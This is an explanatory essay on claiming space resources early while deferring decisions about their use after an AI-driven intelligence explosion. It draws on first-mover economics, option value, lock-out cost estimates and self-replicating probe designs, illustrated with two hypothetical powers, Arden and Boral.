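# Claiming resources now while deferring decisions on their use

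## The proposal and the dilemma it answers

Claiming resources now while deferring decisions on their use is a strategy that some writers on the long-term future have proposed for a world with very advanced AI. Such AI could bring within reach resources that hardly anyone uses today, including the best orbits, the Moon, the asteroids, most of the Sun's light and, much later, other stars. These writers think people should work out what the resources are for before using them, but fear that anyone who stops to think will lose them to someone who does not. They therefore propose separating two steps that usually go together. An actor would first secure the resource, committing itself as little as it can, and decide how to use it later.

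The worry about time comes from forecasts of how fast AI might change the world. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably drive a century's worth of technological progress in under ten years. They expect hard-to-reverse decisions to arrive in quick succession, including decisions about races to grab resources beyond Earth, while people and institutions would not speed up to match. They illustrate this by imagining the last hundred years compressed into ten. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum.

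### Two powers and an empty solar system

Suppose two powers, Arden and Boral, become able at the same time to build machines that mine asteroids, gather sunlight and copy themselves. Arden's government wants to spend ten years finding out what its people want from space, and they may conclude that much of it should stay as it is. Boral has no such doubts and launches at once. If its machines double in number every month, each one launched becomes 4,096 within a year. At that rate, they would run out of material in the solar system before the ten years were up, so Arden's citizens may have little left to decide about by the time they reach an answer.

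Arden could copy Boral, but it would then have to tell its machines what to build before anyone had thought the matter through. By the time it changed its mind, the machines might have rebuilt half the asteroid belt.

Nobody is in this position yet, though milder versions exist. Harvard's Belfer Center describes the Moon's south pole, which probably holds water ice, as a focal point of competition between the United States and China, and notes that arriving first can bring influence over later access. In his August 2025 essay *How to make the future better*, MacAskill warns of a more extreme case, in which a single country or company could turn a temporary technological lead into permanent material superiority by grabbing unowned resources in the solar system. Its energy supply alone might grow a billionfold.

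First-mover pressure is the incentive to act early because whoever arrives first can keep others out or outgrow them. McClintock, Langeland and Spirtas, in *First Mover Typology for the Space Domain*, a RAND study, complain that military planners often talk of first movers without defining the term and assume that moving first brings an advantage. Arden faces two separate threats. The first is that Boral might shut it out, by occupying the best sites or by shooting down its rockets. Stone, Parrack and Moorhouse (2026), in *Could a first mover lock everyone out of outer space?*, try to estimate the cost of both methods. The second is that Boral might leave Arden alone and simply outgrow it, using each month's machines to build the next month's. An exclusive claim to some asteroids helps Arden with the first threat but does little about the second unless Arden's own holdings can grow too.

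### What the waiting is for

Arden's ten years are a small version of the long reflection, a proposed period in which humanity, safe from catastrophe, works out its values before taking irreversible steps. The philosopher Toby Ord gives the best-known account in *The Precipice* (2020). He did not mean it as an exact plan, and few people think the world could pause for a thousand years to reflect. The 2026 essay *For A Deep Reflection* defends a similar idea, with superintelligent AI doing much of the work of reflection. It is a good guide to what advocates of early claims want to protect.

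Much of the essay's case is historical. If people had gone to the stars a few hundred years ago, they might have taken slavery with them. Sixty years ago they would have taken segregation, and today they might take factory farming. Earlier societies also believed they were free of serious moral error, and the essay argues that there is no reason to trust the same belief now.

A mistaken moral theory could do as much harm as a mistaken custom. The essay's example comes from population ethics, the study of how to compare futures that contain different numbers of people. Totalism adds up everyone's welfare, while a critical-level view first subtracts a fixed threshold from each person's welfare. For a trillion people with a welfare of 0.5 each and a threshold of 1, the total is plus 500 billion under totalism and minus 500 billion under the critical-level view. If the critical-level view is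 correct, a civilisation that filled space with such lives because it accepted totalism would have produced an enormous disaster.

The essay also predicts that some of the best uses of space will look odd at first, so nobody would campaign for them without long study. It further predicts that unplanned settlement would lose much of the available value to ruthless competition. None of this requires objective moral truth, just as people who think beauty is a matter of taste can still plan a garden with care.

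The argument is less convincing on how much reflection is enough. The essay argues that anyone who doubts that more thought brings better decisions should want people to give big decisions less thought than they do now, since the present amount is unlikely to be exactly right. But a sceptic can accept that a little more thought would help and still doubt that a great deal more would. A reader makes roughly this point in the comments, arguing that any step of reasoning may be wrong, so a long chain of thought accumulates errors if it is never tested against the world, in morality as elsewhere. The reader adds that humanity might die out while it reflects, and concludes that reflection is good alongside expansion but not if it delays expansion much. The essay proposes reflecting before expanding.

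The length of the reflection matters a great deal to Arden, because Boral grows with every extra year. Torges (2026), in *How long is the long reflection?*, recalls that in 2018 MacAskill spoke of ten billion people debating for 10,000 years, and elsewhere of perhaps a million years. Torges has the impression that people in the field now take seriously a reflection of weeks or months, because they assume AI would speed up moral thought along with everything else. If they are right, the dilemma almost disappears for anyone with a few months' lead.

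Torges doubts it, and distinguishes two kinds of reflection. One is learning, or coming to more accurate beliefs, which AI can speed up enormously. The other is becoming, or changing what one values, which AI can do much less to speed up. Suppose an AI simulates a woman's future self and reports that, after enough thought, she would come to value one particular crystalline structure above all else. If she doesn't value it today, the report won't make her do so. It gives her one more thing to consider, but the choice is still hers. She could hand the decision to an AI, but she would have to choose which AI, and that raises the original question again. On this view, the slow part of reflection takes place on the timescale of a human life.

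The argument relies on the idea that at least some questions of value have no factual answer. Torges accepts that if moral facts exist, AI could help people find them sooner, but adds that people would still have to come to care about them. If this is even partly right, a claim on resources must hold for longer than six months, and perhaps for decades.

### Three responses and three conditions

Arden can decide now how to use the resources and send out machines with a fixed purpose, hold off entirely, or claim the resources now and decide later.

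Holding off works well if everybody does it. *Space governance*, a problem profile by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, says that serious delays sometimes need more international agreement than anyone can get. Private companies see a large and growing industry, and governments worry about what their adversaries will do in orbit.

Delay still has defenders. *A nightwatchman on every probe*, from Forethought, the research group that also published MacAskill and Moorhouse's paper, proposes that every probe leaving the solar system should carry a superintelligent AI guard. The guard would enforce a short universal code: respect property, do not destroy the universe, and do not create suffering on an astronomical scale. The first launches might have to wait until people had reflected on the code, rather than going ahead with rules to be added later, because a colony without a guard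 might outrun or overpower a guard sent afterwards. The piece acknowledges that even this cautious approach would fix some rules permanently, and so is itself a case of lock-in, meaning an arrangement that becomes practically impossible to reverse.

The third response combines claiming with deferral. A claim is any step that gives an actor lasting control of a resource, or a recognised right to it, before the resource is put to its final use. Deferral means leaving that final use undecided until after a later process of reflection. A rough calculation with invented figures shows the appeal of combining them. Suppose Arden gets half of the solar system if it moves now and a twentieth if it waits. Suppose also that it would achieve 20% of the good its share makes possible if it acted on its present values, and 80% if it acted after reflection. The calculation leaves out whatever good or harm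 Boral does with its own part.

| Response | Arden's share | How well Arden uses it | Good achieved, as part of the possible total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide now | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Hold off | 5% | 80% | 4% |
| Claim now, decide later | 50% | 80% | 40% |

The last row of the table relies on the assumptions that claiming is free and that it does not affect Arden's later judgement. Both could be false. The table omits a third assumption, about returning what Arden has taken. These three assumptions give three conditions that a claim has to meet.

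Claiming resources now has to use little material and energy, delay the reflection little, and add little risk of war with Boral. The figures above leave a wide margin, since these losses would have to amount to three quarters of Arden's share before deciding now did equally well.

Arden must also be able to undo its claim. After ten years of thought, its citizens might conclude that the asteroids should belong to everyone, or that nobody should have touched them. The reason for waiting is option value, the extra worth of being able to choose after learning more. An irreversible claim gives up part of that value at the start.

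The last condition is that the claim must not bias the later choice. A value-neutral claim leaves every later use as open, and as likely to be chosen, as if the claim had not been needed. The requirement about likelihood makes this a demanding standard. Arden might cover the Moon with factories and keep the legal power to turn it into a nature reserve, but by then a large workforce and several ministries would have an interest in the factories. On expansion to other stars, the writer Holden Karnofsky, quoted by 80,000 Hours, suggests that whoever runs the expansion might determine who is in charge of the settlements and what values they hold, for billions of years. In the table, this kind of bias moves the 80% back towards 20%. It is also harder to notice than a cost, because Arden would still believe it had reflected freely.

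The sections that follow test actual and proposed claims against these conditions.

### Four kinds of claim

The proposals differ mainly in what keeps other people off the resource.

Settlers make a physical claim by occupying a resource. They place machines on an asteroid or around a star, and a latecomer would have to dislodge those machines. Carl Shulman set out the main idea in 2012, that settlers who care about welfare can spread almost as fast as settlers who care only about spreading, provided they delay producing welfare until the expansion is nearly over. They would use von Neumann probes, spacecraft that build copies of themselves from material they find on arrival. Such claims are safest under defence dominance, meaning that holding territory or resources is much easier than taking them by force.

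In a delegated claim, AI systems acquire wealth and power for people who have not yet decided what they want. In a 2019 essay, Paul Christiano called such wealth and power "flexible influence" because they can later serve whatever goals their holder settles on. In 2021 he proposed leaving the competition to AI while people deliberate at their own pace.

A legal claim is a right that others recognise, and someone can hold one without ever having been near the place. States have long experience with such rights on Earth and in orbit. 80,000 Hours lists allocating property in advance as a promising way to avoid the worst outcomes in space, and MacAskill and Moorhouse want work to start early on a legal framework for property claims beyond Earth.

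The fourth kind is the agreed share, in which rivals divide resources that none of them yet holds. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (March 2026) imagines that the United States and China each have an even chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one actor to impose its will on all the others. It suggests that both might prefer a guaranteed split to the gamble. Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* warns that people could sign such deals before they are wise enough to judge them.

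Arden can make a physical or a delegated claim without asking anybody. A legal claim or an agreed share needs Boral's cooperation, as holding off does, but the request is smaller. Boral has to leave Arden's part alone, but it does not have to stop or to share Arden's doubts about what space is for.

Most of the recent work on these questions comes from Forethought, which wrote in 2025 and 2026 about the race for space resources and about path dependence, the tendency of early events to shape later outcomes even after their causes are gone. Some of this work concerns the next few years more than the distant future. Forethought's *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance (with Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson)* (2026), a podcast episode from November, discusses why SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying, and why that could shape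 a bargain between the United States and China even without a space race.

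## What an early claim is worth

Making a claim costs money and may start a quarrel, so Arden first needs to know what it would lose by waiting. It could lose resources in two ways, at very different rates. Some would be lost even if Arden had no rivals, as stars burn down and distant galaxies recede. Boral could take others in the meantime.

### Delay without rivals

Nick Bostrom's 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste* makes the best-known argument that delay causes great losses. Advanced technology could support an enormous number of happy lives in the reachable part of the universe, so every year without them is a loss. If ten billion people could live around each star in the local supercluster of galaxies, more than ten trillion potential lives are lost with each second of delay.

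Yet Bostrom argues that a utilitarian who counts every future life equally should put reducing the risk of extinction ahead of speed. The future could last for billions of years, so a year's delay would lose only a tiny fraction of it, while extinction would lose it all. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would therefore justify a delay of more than ten million years. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today has more reason to hurry, because those people may die before the technology that could help them arrives.

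Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, uses cosmology to calculate how much of the universe becomes unreachable each year. A signal that leaves Earth today at the speed of light can eventually reach anything within 16.5 billion light years, a sphere that contains about 20 billion galaxies. The expansion of space is accelerating, so anyone who sets out later can reach less. The sphere's radius, measured on a grid that stretches with space, shrinks by about one light year every year. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the sphere loses about three parts in 16.5 billion of its volume each year, which Ord puts at one part in five billion, or three galaxies.

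| Length of delay | Part of the reachable universe lost |
|---|---|
| 10 years | 0.0000002% |
| 10,000 years | 0.0002% |
| 1 million years | 0.02% |
| 100 million years | 2% |
| 1 billion years | 20% |
| 10 billion years | 80% |

The top two rows apply Ord's yearly rate to Arden's ten years and to the 10,000-year debate MacAskill once imagined. The other rows give Ord's own figures.

Almost any benefit from waiting outweighs losses this small. Ord's examples are faster spacecraft, a better chance of surviving until launch, and a better use of each galaxy on arrival. Craft that travel at a tenth of the speed of light can reach only a thousandth as much matter as craft that travel at nearly light speed. A 0.007% increase in speed would make up for a delay of a million years. In *The Precipice*, Ord had already warned against "a grand strategy of haste" for the same reason.

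In a discussion of his 2021 proposal, Paul Christiano guessed that delay loses about a billionth of the value per year. That is five times Ord's rate, but a century of waiting would still lose only one part in ten million.

Ord's calculation depends on the standard cosmological model, in which the expansion of space keeps accelerating. If that model is wrong, the limits will need recalculating. The fraction lost each year is similar within the solar system. Nearly all of the Sun's light now goes unused, but the Sun will shine for about five billion more years, so a year's waste is about one part in five billion of its remaining light.

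### Delay with a rival

According to New Space Economy's *First Mover Typology for the Space Domain (RAND 2023)* (2023), a summary of the RAND study, a first-mover advantage should be measured as the difference between what an actor gets by moving and what it could expect if it waited. That expectation depends on how the adversary behaves. The summary adds that an advantage from being first to innovate or invest can fade as adversaries adapt.

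Jordan Stone, the lock-out study's first author, has modelled a race in which the first mover's advantage grows instead. A country or company mines asteroids, makes thin solar collectors from the material, puts them in orbit around the Sun, and uses their power to mine more. The result is eventually a Dyson swarm, a cloud of collectors that catches much of the Sun's output. Stone builds on a 2013 plan by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg to build one from the planet Mercury. In that plan, the mining takes 31 years, and 99% of the material comes in the last four. A rival who starts slightly late can therefore seem to keep up for decades and then fall far behind. In Stone's version, the first mover has about five times as much energy as the rival after 36 years.

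Catching up becomes expensive well before then. Stone calculates that after four years of this feedback, the first mover has about 80 times the collector area it began with, and after five years about 150 times. To catch up, a latecomer has to launch that much collector area from Earth. If the first mover spent $500 million, matching it would cost $40 billion after four years and $75 billion after five. Stone thinks the time needed to build and launch so much hardware might make catching up impossible at any price.

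Growing 80-fold in four years means doubling about every seven and a half months. If machines double every *d* years, a latecomer needs 2^(*t*/*d*) times the original outlay to match a head start of *t* years. The size of the danger therefore depends almost entirely on the doubling time, which nobody knows. With a doubling time of five years, a latecomer needs only 1.7 times the original outlay to match a four-year head start. If Boral's machines double every month, the latecomer needs 280 trillion times as much.

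Stone estimated that a full swarm would take between 20 and 60 years to build. One commenter on the model calculated that a billion-kilogram colony that doubled every month could take Mercury apart in about four years. Stone agreed that the older plan's five-year construction time was too cautious for a world with very advanced AI, and suggested days or weeks per collector, unless a scarce material such as argon for the thrusters limited the rate of construction.

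The same commenter doubted that anyone would get a head start. A power that can build self-copying industry in space can presumably build it on Earth too, and every such power would expand as fast as it could. Waiting a year would then be like the United States deciding not to grow for a century. Stone answered that a country lagging on Earth might still overtake the leader by moving to space early. Another reader suspected that growth on Earth would give someone a decisive advantage before space mattered.

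Stone had suggested that a first mover might pass off its swarm as an asteroid mine, though he gave this only a 20% chance of working, and not for long. The critic objected that developing the swarm would itself be hard to hide, because it would take a research effort larger than Apollo, and compared the gap between today's space research and a self-copying factory in deep space to the gap between a medieval blacksmith and a gigafactory.

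The objection about universal growth is stronger against Arden's option of holding off than against its option of claiming and deferring. If every power is expanding, the serious mistake is to stop expanding. Arden can keep building general-purpose industry while it leaves the final use open, as long as the industry doesn't determine that use.

Stone's race involves no force and little fencing-off, but the lock-out study by Stone and colleagues looks at both. Soft lock-out means raising a competitor's costs without force, by taking scarce assets that have no good substitute. The main examples are useful orbital bands, which a first mover could fill with data centres, and the best sites on the Moon. The study estimates that this could make a comparable presence in space $49–73 billion more expensive for a rival, a premium of 5–7% on a build of about $1 trillion. That extra cost would hardly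 make Boral give up, and Arden would not lose much by arriving too late for the best sites.

Hard lock-out means keeping others out of space by force. The study concentrates on interceptors in orbit that would destroy rockets as they climbed from Earth. Such a system would cost roughly $150–390 billion to set up, or $0.6–1.6 trillion over 20 years, if it covered only today's fixed launch sites. The United States could afford it, and already plans a similarly capable missile defence, Golden Dome, at an estimated $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Rivals could respond by launching many rockets at once, destroying the interceptors or threatening war on Earth. In its podcast episode on the subject, Forethought adds jamming, hacking, ground-based lasers and strikes on launch sites. Avi Parrack, who co-wrote the study, expects the United States to build the capability but refrain from using it.

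Stone and colleagues give about a 10% chance that power in space will simply mirror power on Earth. They give an 85% chance of a large lead that a well-resourced follower could still close, with the lead coming mainly from growth in space and slightly from lock-out. They give only a 5% chance of a lock-out that brings a decisive strategic advantage. These estimates are judgements, but they suggest that Arden should worry more about others outgrowing it in space than about being locked out.

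A power that starts with far more industry than its rival can also pause for a while without falling behind. Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (abstract in Forethought's *Our research*) makes this argument about AI. The United States could probably slow its most advanced AI research for safety while competing with China, because it has about nine times China's AI computing power. The main danger is two setbacks at once, such as slowing down while export controls fail. The same reasoning applies to asteroids. A ninefold advantage in machines equals a little over three doublings, so the leader could pause for about three years before its rival caught up if the rival's machines doubled every year, but for only about three months if they doubled every month.

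### Whether a claim lasts

A claim is useful only if its holder can keep it, and that depends on defence dominance, meaning that holding a resource takes much less effort than seizing it. Suppose Boral needs ten times as much effort to seize an asteroid as Arden needs to guard it. Arden can then post a modest guard and leave the asteroid idle while it decides what to do with it. If the ratio is reversed, Arden needs ten times Boral's effort to keep an asteroid that produces nothing. It will be tempted to turn the asteroid into weapons, which would decide the asteroid's use. Deferral therefore needs defence dominance even more than ordinary ownership does, because an owner who is using a resource can put some of what it produces towards guarding it.

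Stone thinks defence would be easier in a war between settled star systems. He guesses that a system could hold off an attacker of equal size with about a fifth of its energy, and perhaps with a twentieth. A cloud of debris around the system would absorb the leading edge of an attack and give warning of the rest. The defender could use nearby material and sunlight for repairs, while the attacker would have to send everything across interstellar space. An attacker 100 light years away would also see its target as it was a century ago, and news of whether a strike had worked would take another century to reach it.

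Those advantages take time to build, so an early claim is weakest at the beginning. Stone expects fighting between spacecraft to favour the attacker when settlers have only just arrived, and thinks this stage might last about 20 years, until they have a basic swarm.

The region around Earth looks even worse. McClintock and colleagues note a perception that space favours attack, and the economist Alexander Salter describes a danger that has grown quickly. In 2016 he wrote that one could usually ignore the deliberate destruction of spacecraft, because it would damage a country's reputation too much. Five years later Russia blew up one of its own satellites and scattered more than 1,500 trackable fragments. *The tragedy of the orbital commons* (Salter, 2026) reports that the United States acknowledged in September 2026 that it has weapons in orbit.

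A rival can also spoil a claim without attacking it. Occupying an orbit around the Sun does not secure the light that reaches it, because, as Stone points out, anyone could place solar collectors closer in and shade those further out. The owners of the shaded collectors might respond by moving closer still, until the heat became too difficult to shed or the hardware melted.

Defence dominance also has a drawback. If Arden can easily hold what it claims, so can Boral, and latecomers stay behind, so the pressure to move first is at its highest. If territory is easy to take, the stronger power eventually gets it whoever arrived first, so there is less reason to rush but also less point in claiming early. Christiano discussed this case with a reader who feared that rivals might burn up the resources of space in wars. He thought this was perhaps the most likely single reason why people would need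 to settle everything before they expand, though he put at least as much weight on the general value of keeping options open.

### The value of choosing later

Even with no known rival, Arden has a reason not to use the asteroids in whatever way looks best today. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher explained why in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), using the example of wild land that a government could either develop or preserve. Damming a valley is irreversible, whereas preserving it leaves the government free to dam it later. If the government expects to learn more about what the valley is worth, simply comparing average benefits will lead it to build too soon. Arrow and Fisher showed that this is true even if the government is indifferent to risk.

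Suppose the right use of the asteroids is worth 100 and the wrong use 20, and Arden has even odds of picking correctly today. Choosing now is worth 60 on average. If a few years of thought would reveal the right use for certain, choosing later is worth 100. Option value is the difference:

option value = average value of the best choice after learning − value of the best choice before learning = 100 − 60 = 40

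There is a gain only if reflection has a real chance of changing the decision. If Arden's government would build the same factories whatever its citizens concluded, the option to decide later is worth nothing.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to business in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). In one of their examples, a factory costs $1,600 to build and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $200 this year, and from next year the price will be either $300 or $100 permanently, with equal odds. At an interest rate of 10%, the expected profit from building today is $600, which would ordinarily justify building. But if the firm waits a year and builds only if the price rises, its expected profit in today's money is $773, even though it gives up a year of sales.

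The firm in this example can safely wait because nobody else can build its factory. Arden has no such protection, and a claim is an attempt to get it. In financial terms, the cost of the claim is the price of the option to choose later.

### How a race uses up the prize

Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole analyzed how rivalry affects the value of waiting in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (1985). In their model, two firms can each adopt a new technology that gets cheaper every year. Both would like to wait, but a firm makes extra profit while it is the only one with the technology. If one plans to adopt in year ten, the other does better to adopt in year nine, and the first then prefers year eight. The date moves earlier until the added cost of adopting early cancels the advantage of being first, leaving the leader no better off than the follower.

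In their model, both firms may also wait and adopt late if the gain from adopting first is small enough. Arden and Boral have room to do the same if space resembles soft lock-out, with its 5–7% premium, but very little if it resembles Stone's race to build collectors, where growth compounds.

Property law can make the waste worse. David Haddock's *First Possession versus Optimal Timing* (1986) examines the rule that a resource belongs to whoever takes possession first. Under that rule, people take possession before the resource is worth using, and competition can push their combined spending up to the resource's full value. If Arden and Boral have equal chances of winning a resource worth 100, each may be willing to spend up to 50, so together they may spend the full 100.

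*The Race for Property Rights* (Anderson and Hill, 1990) discusses a real case, the American frontier. Homestead laws gave land to people who lived on it and farmed it, so settlers moved in before farming was profitable. Suppose a plot will be worth 100 once farming is profitable, and a family loses 10 for every year it arrives early. Some family will be willing to come almost ten years early, and failed harvests and hardship will cancel out nearly all the land's value. If the government had sold the plot instead, the buyer could have left it empty until farming was profitable. Similarly, if Arden can secure an asteroid only by working it, the race to claim it will bring the machines there too early, and they will start using the asteroid before anyone has decided what it is for.

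A race to claim a resource can also damage it. Salter treats crowded orbits as a common-pool resource, meaning that it is hard to keep people out and each user degrades the resource for the rest. He argues that neither markets nor governments have solved the debris problem. If Arden and Boral both hurried to fill the same orbits, they might use up the orbits' value and also leave debris in them.

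Another weakness of claiming without deciding is that it commits the claimant only partly. In *The Limits of Limited Commitment*, Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier (2024) study a firm that can't commit to an exact level of output but can publicly rule some levels out before it and a rival choose. They place their work in a line of research that includes Michael Spence's 1977 model, in which a company builds more capacity than it ends up using and a possible newcomer can see it. An idle claim on an asteroid is a similar move.

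A firm can gain from partial commitment. In one example, the leading firm can promise to produce either at least 1.5 units or less than 1.5. It promises the higher range, the rival produces nothing, and the leader earns about a fifth more than it would if it could not make a promise.

But an early claim can also backfire. In another example, the leader must choose between a narrow band of low outputs and everything outside that band. If it chooses the outputs outside the band, the rival may expect it to produce very little and so increase its own output. The leader would then like to produce a moderate amount, but it has ruled that amount out, and its best remaining choice is a very low output. To avoid this, it may settle for the narrow band, where it earns about a third less than it would with no commitment.

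These models describe two firms choosing quantities, so they apply to asteroids only by analogy. The analogy suggests that Arden should be firm about holding its claim and open only about how it will use it. If Boral takes "we have not decided" to mean "we might leave if you push us", it has a reason to challenge the claim. This firmness conflicts with Arden's wish to be able to undo its claim.

### A worked example

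The following calculation combines the two clocks with the option value. As before, the right use is worth 100 and the wrong one 20. A resource lost to Boral is worth 0 to Arden, and taking the resource costs Arden 10 no matter when it does so.

If Arden chooses now, with even odds of being right, it gets 60 on average, less the cost of 10, which leaves 50.

If Arden waits without claiming the resource, Boral takes it with probability *q*. Otherwise Arden finishes its reflection, takes the resource and uses it correctly, for a net gain of 90. Waiting is therefore worth 90(1 − *q*).

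If Arden claims the resource and holds it, the main risk is no longer Boral but that the machines, companies and agencies that made the claim will fix the use before the reflection is over. Call the chance of this *e*, and suppose that a use fixed this way is the right one only one time in four, so that it is worth 40 on average, or 30 after costs. With probability 1 − *e*, Arden stays free to choose and gets 90. Claiming and holding is therefore worth 90(1 − *e*) + 30*e*, or 90 − 60*e*.

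Claiming is better than choosing now if *e* is below 2/3, and better than waiting if *e* is below 1.5*q*. It is the best course only when *e* is below both thresholds.

| Chance that a rival takes it (*q*) | Value of waiting | Claiming is best while *e* is below | Best course above that limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 81 | 0.15 | Waiting |
| 0.2 | 72 | 0.30 | Waiting |
| 0.4 | 54 | 0.60 | Waiting |
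| 0.5 | 45 | 0.67 | Choosing now |
| 0.8 | 18 | 0.67 | Choosing now |

When rivals are unlikely to move, a claim is worth making only if the machinery is very unlikely to lock in how the resources are used. At *q* = 0.2, a 30% chance of lock-in is enough to make waiting better. Anyone who recommends claiming under these conditions has to show that the machinery will leave the choice open, not just that a rival might appear.

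Stronger competition makes claiming more attractive only until *q* reaches 4/9. Above that, waiting is worth less than 50, so Arden's best alternative to claiming is to choose now, and the limit stays at 2/3 however high *q* rises. If a claim is very likely to determine its own use, Arden would do better to choose openly with the knowledge it has.

The limit of 2/3 depends on the assumption that machinery chooses worse than people do today. That seems plausible for machinery that Arden selected for speed and endurance, but it could be wrong. If a use fixed by machinery were right half the time, as Arden's present guess is, claiming would never be worse than choosing now. What Arden gives up to take the resource doesn't affect the limit, because it gives up the same amount whether it claims or chooses now. A race that makes Arden give up more does make both options less attractive than an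 agreement to slow down.

The calculation leaves out the cost of holding a resource unused. If guarding and maintaining the claim costs 6 in total, the limit on *e* at *q* = 0.2 falls from 0.3 to 0.2. The calculation also assumes that a claim is perfectly secure. If Boral has a 10% chance of seizing the resource anyway, the limit falls to about 0.15. Poor defences therefore weaken the case for claiming as much as a large bias does.

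Boral's use is also unlikely to be worth exactly nothing. Boral's people may be happy in the settlements they build, and Boral might even reflect later and do well. If Arden values Boral's use at 40, the limit falls to 0.17 at *q* = 0.2 and to 0.42 at *q* = 0.5. If Boral would do something terrible, worth −50, the limit at *q* = 0.2 rises to 0.47. How strongly Arden should want to get there first depends on how it values Boral's use, a question of value that it may not have finished thinking about.

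In practice, *q* and *e* also depend partly on what Arden does. The quickest way to secure a resource is to send machines that copy themselves early and seldom wait for instructions, but those machines are also the most likely to fix the resource's use before anyone has chosen it. And if Boral takes Arden's launch as the start of a race, it will speed up, and Arden will be more likely to lose whatever it has not yet claimed.

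## Probes that settle first and take orders later

Suppose Arden claims resources physically, by launching self-copying probes before its ten years of reflection begin. It tells them where to go but not what to build there. Each probe has to cross space, land, copy itself, hold the resources it finds, receive instructions and carry them out. Researchers who have studied the first three stages think they would take surprisingly few resources. Most of the difficulties come afterwards, while the probes wait for instructions.

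### Launch and arrival

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) worked out how a civilisation might send a probe to every galaxy it can still reach. They wanted to know why nobody has seen aliens if spreading is so easy. They assumed that people will eventually be able to copy anything nature does and automate any task.

The energy comes from the Mercury swarm that Stone later used in his model. Construction starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on the planet's surface and continues in five-year cycles of mining, manufacturing and moving collectors into orbit. A commenter on a video retelling by Rational Animations said that taking Mercury apart in about a year would mean removing a thousand tonnes of material an hour from every square metre. Calculating from the planet's mass and surface area gives about half that, 500 tonnes. Over the four years in which the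 original plan does nearly all its mining, the rate falls to about 125 tonnes, which is still hard to picture. Slower mining would delay the launch without making it much more expensive.

The part of the probe that copies itself might weigh 30 grams, a figure Armstrong and Sandberg chose partly by analogy with acorns. The smallest acorns weigh about a gram, yet each can build a large solar-powered structure that makes more acorns. Armstrong and Sandberg's cautious upper limit for this part of the probe is 500 tonnes. Electromagnetic guns would fire the probes, so each would carry only the fuel it needed to stop.

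| How the probe brakes | Speed (share of light speed) | Launch mass | Galaxies in reach | Launch time, 30 g copier | Launch time, 500 t copier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission rocket | 50% | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion rocket | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter rocket | 99% | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |
| No rocket | 99% | 1 kg | 4.1 billion | 24 minutes | 754 years |

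The launch times assume that the swarm's whole output goes into the launch, and the launch masses are for the 30-gram copier. Probes without a rocket rely on the expansion of space to slow them down, which works only for the most distant galaxies.

Dust is the main danger to the probes in flight. At 99% of light speed, a grain weighing about a billionth of a gram hits with the energy of a grenade. Armstrong and Sandberg would therefore send 40 probes to each galaxy at that speed, and two at the lower speeds. They consider dust and rocket efficiency the weakest parts of the design. If large grains were ten times as common as they assume, the probes would have difficulty getting beyond our local group of galaxies.

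Each surviving probe lands on an asteroid or planet, copies itself, builds a swarm around a local star and sends a second wave to the other stars in its galaxy. Two or three generations of probes are enough to reach nearly every star.

### Orders that overtake the probe

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's output could send small craft to every star system in the Milky Way and every reachable galaxy. Each craft would carry an AI with general human-level abilities and tiny general-purpose robots. On arrival they would build up an industrial base, including an array of radio telescopes to receive further instructions, which would allow decisions about how to use the resources to be made after launch. MacAskill presents this as a warning about how soon someone might permanently divide up the stars, not as a plan.

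Instructions would be sent later because nobody has written them yet, not because the probes lack storage space. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that a gram of diamond could hold all the data in the world as of 2013, with room left over for scans of every brain in Britain.

Radio travels faster than any probe, so people at home can go on thinking after the launch. If a probe travels *d* light years at a fraction *v* of light speed, it arrives after *d*/*v* years, while a message takes *d* years. People at home can therefore wait up to *d*/*v* − *d* years after the launch to send orders that will still arrive no later than the probe.

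| Destination | Time to think at 50% of light speed | At 80% | At 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha Centauri (4.4 light years) | 4.4 years | 1.1 years | 16 days |
| A star 1,000 light years away | 1,000 years | 250 years | 10 years |
| The Andromeda galaxy (2.5 million light years) | 2.5 million years | 625,000 years | 25,000 years |

Arden's ten years of reflection would therefore cause no delay at any star more than about 1,000 light years away, even with the fastest probes. At 80% of light speed, that distance falls to 40 light years. If the reflection takes a century, as it might given Torges's argument about slow changes in values, both distances grow tenfold. At nearer stars, the machines would arrive before the answer and would have to hold the star until it came. Arden would also have to keep repeating its message, because nothing would receive a transmission that arrived before the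 antenna was built.

The expansion of space eventually closes this window. In *Space races*, Sandberg (2018) estimates that signals travelling at light speed can ultimately reach about 15% further than probes launched at 99% of that speed. The gap is about two billion light years and shrinks by roughly one light year a year. Arden would therefore have about two billion years to send orders that could still reach the farthest probes, though it could never hear back from them.

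### What it costs to leave the instruction open

A probe that will one day stop to do something worthwhile might lose the race to one that only spreads. Carl Shulman examined this risk in 2012. He imagined two neighbouring civilisations starting to expand into an empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people leading rich, happy lives, and the Locusts only want to expand as fast as they can. If the Locusts were bound to take nearly everything, the Eudaimonians could do little about it. An even split would be half as good as the Eudaimonians taking everything.

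The Eudaimonians can put off creating welfare until the race is over, so their disadvantage depends on how much the instruction to create it later slows their probes. Any probe needs an AI, star charts and a store of technical knowledge, perhaps many exabytes of data in all. An instruction to create welfare later, or to obey orders that follow behind the frontier, might add a billionth to that. The data is a small part of the probe's mass, so the instruction might slow the probe by a trillionth. While the Locusts travelled 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would travel 9,999,999,999.99.

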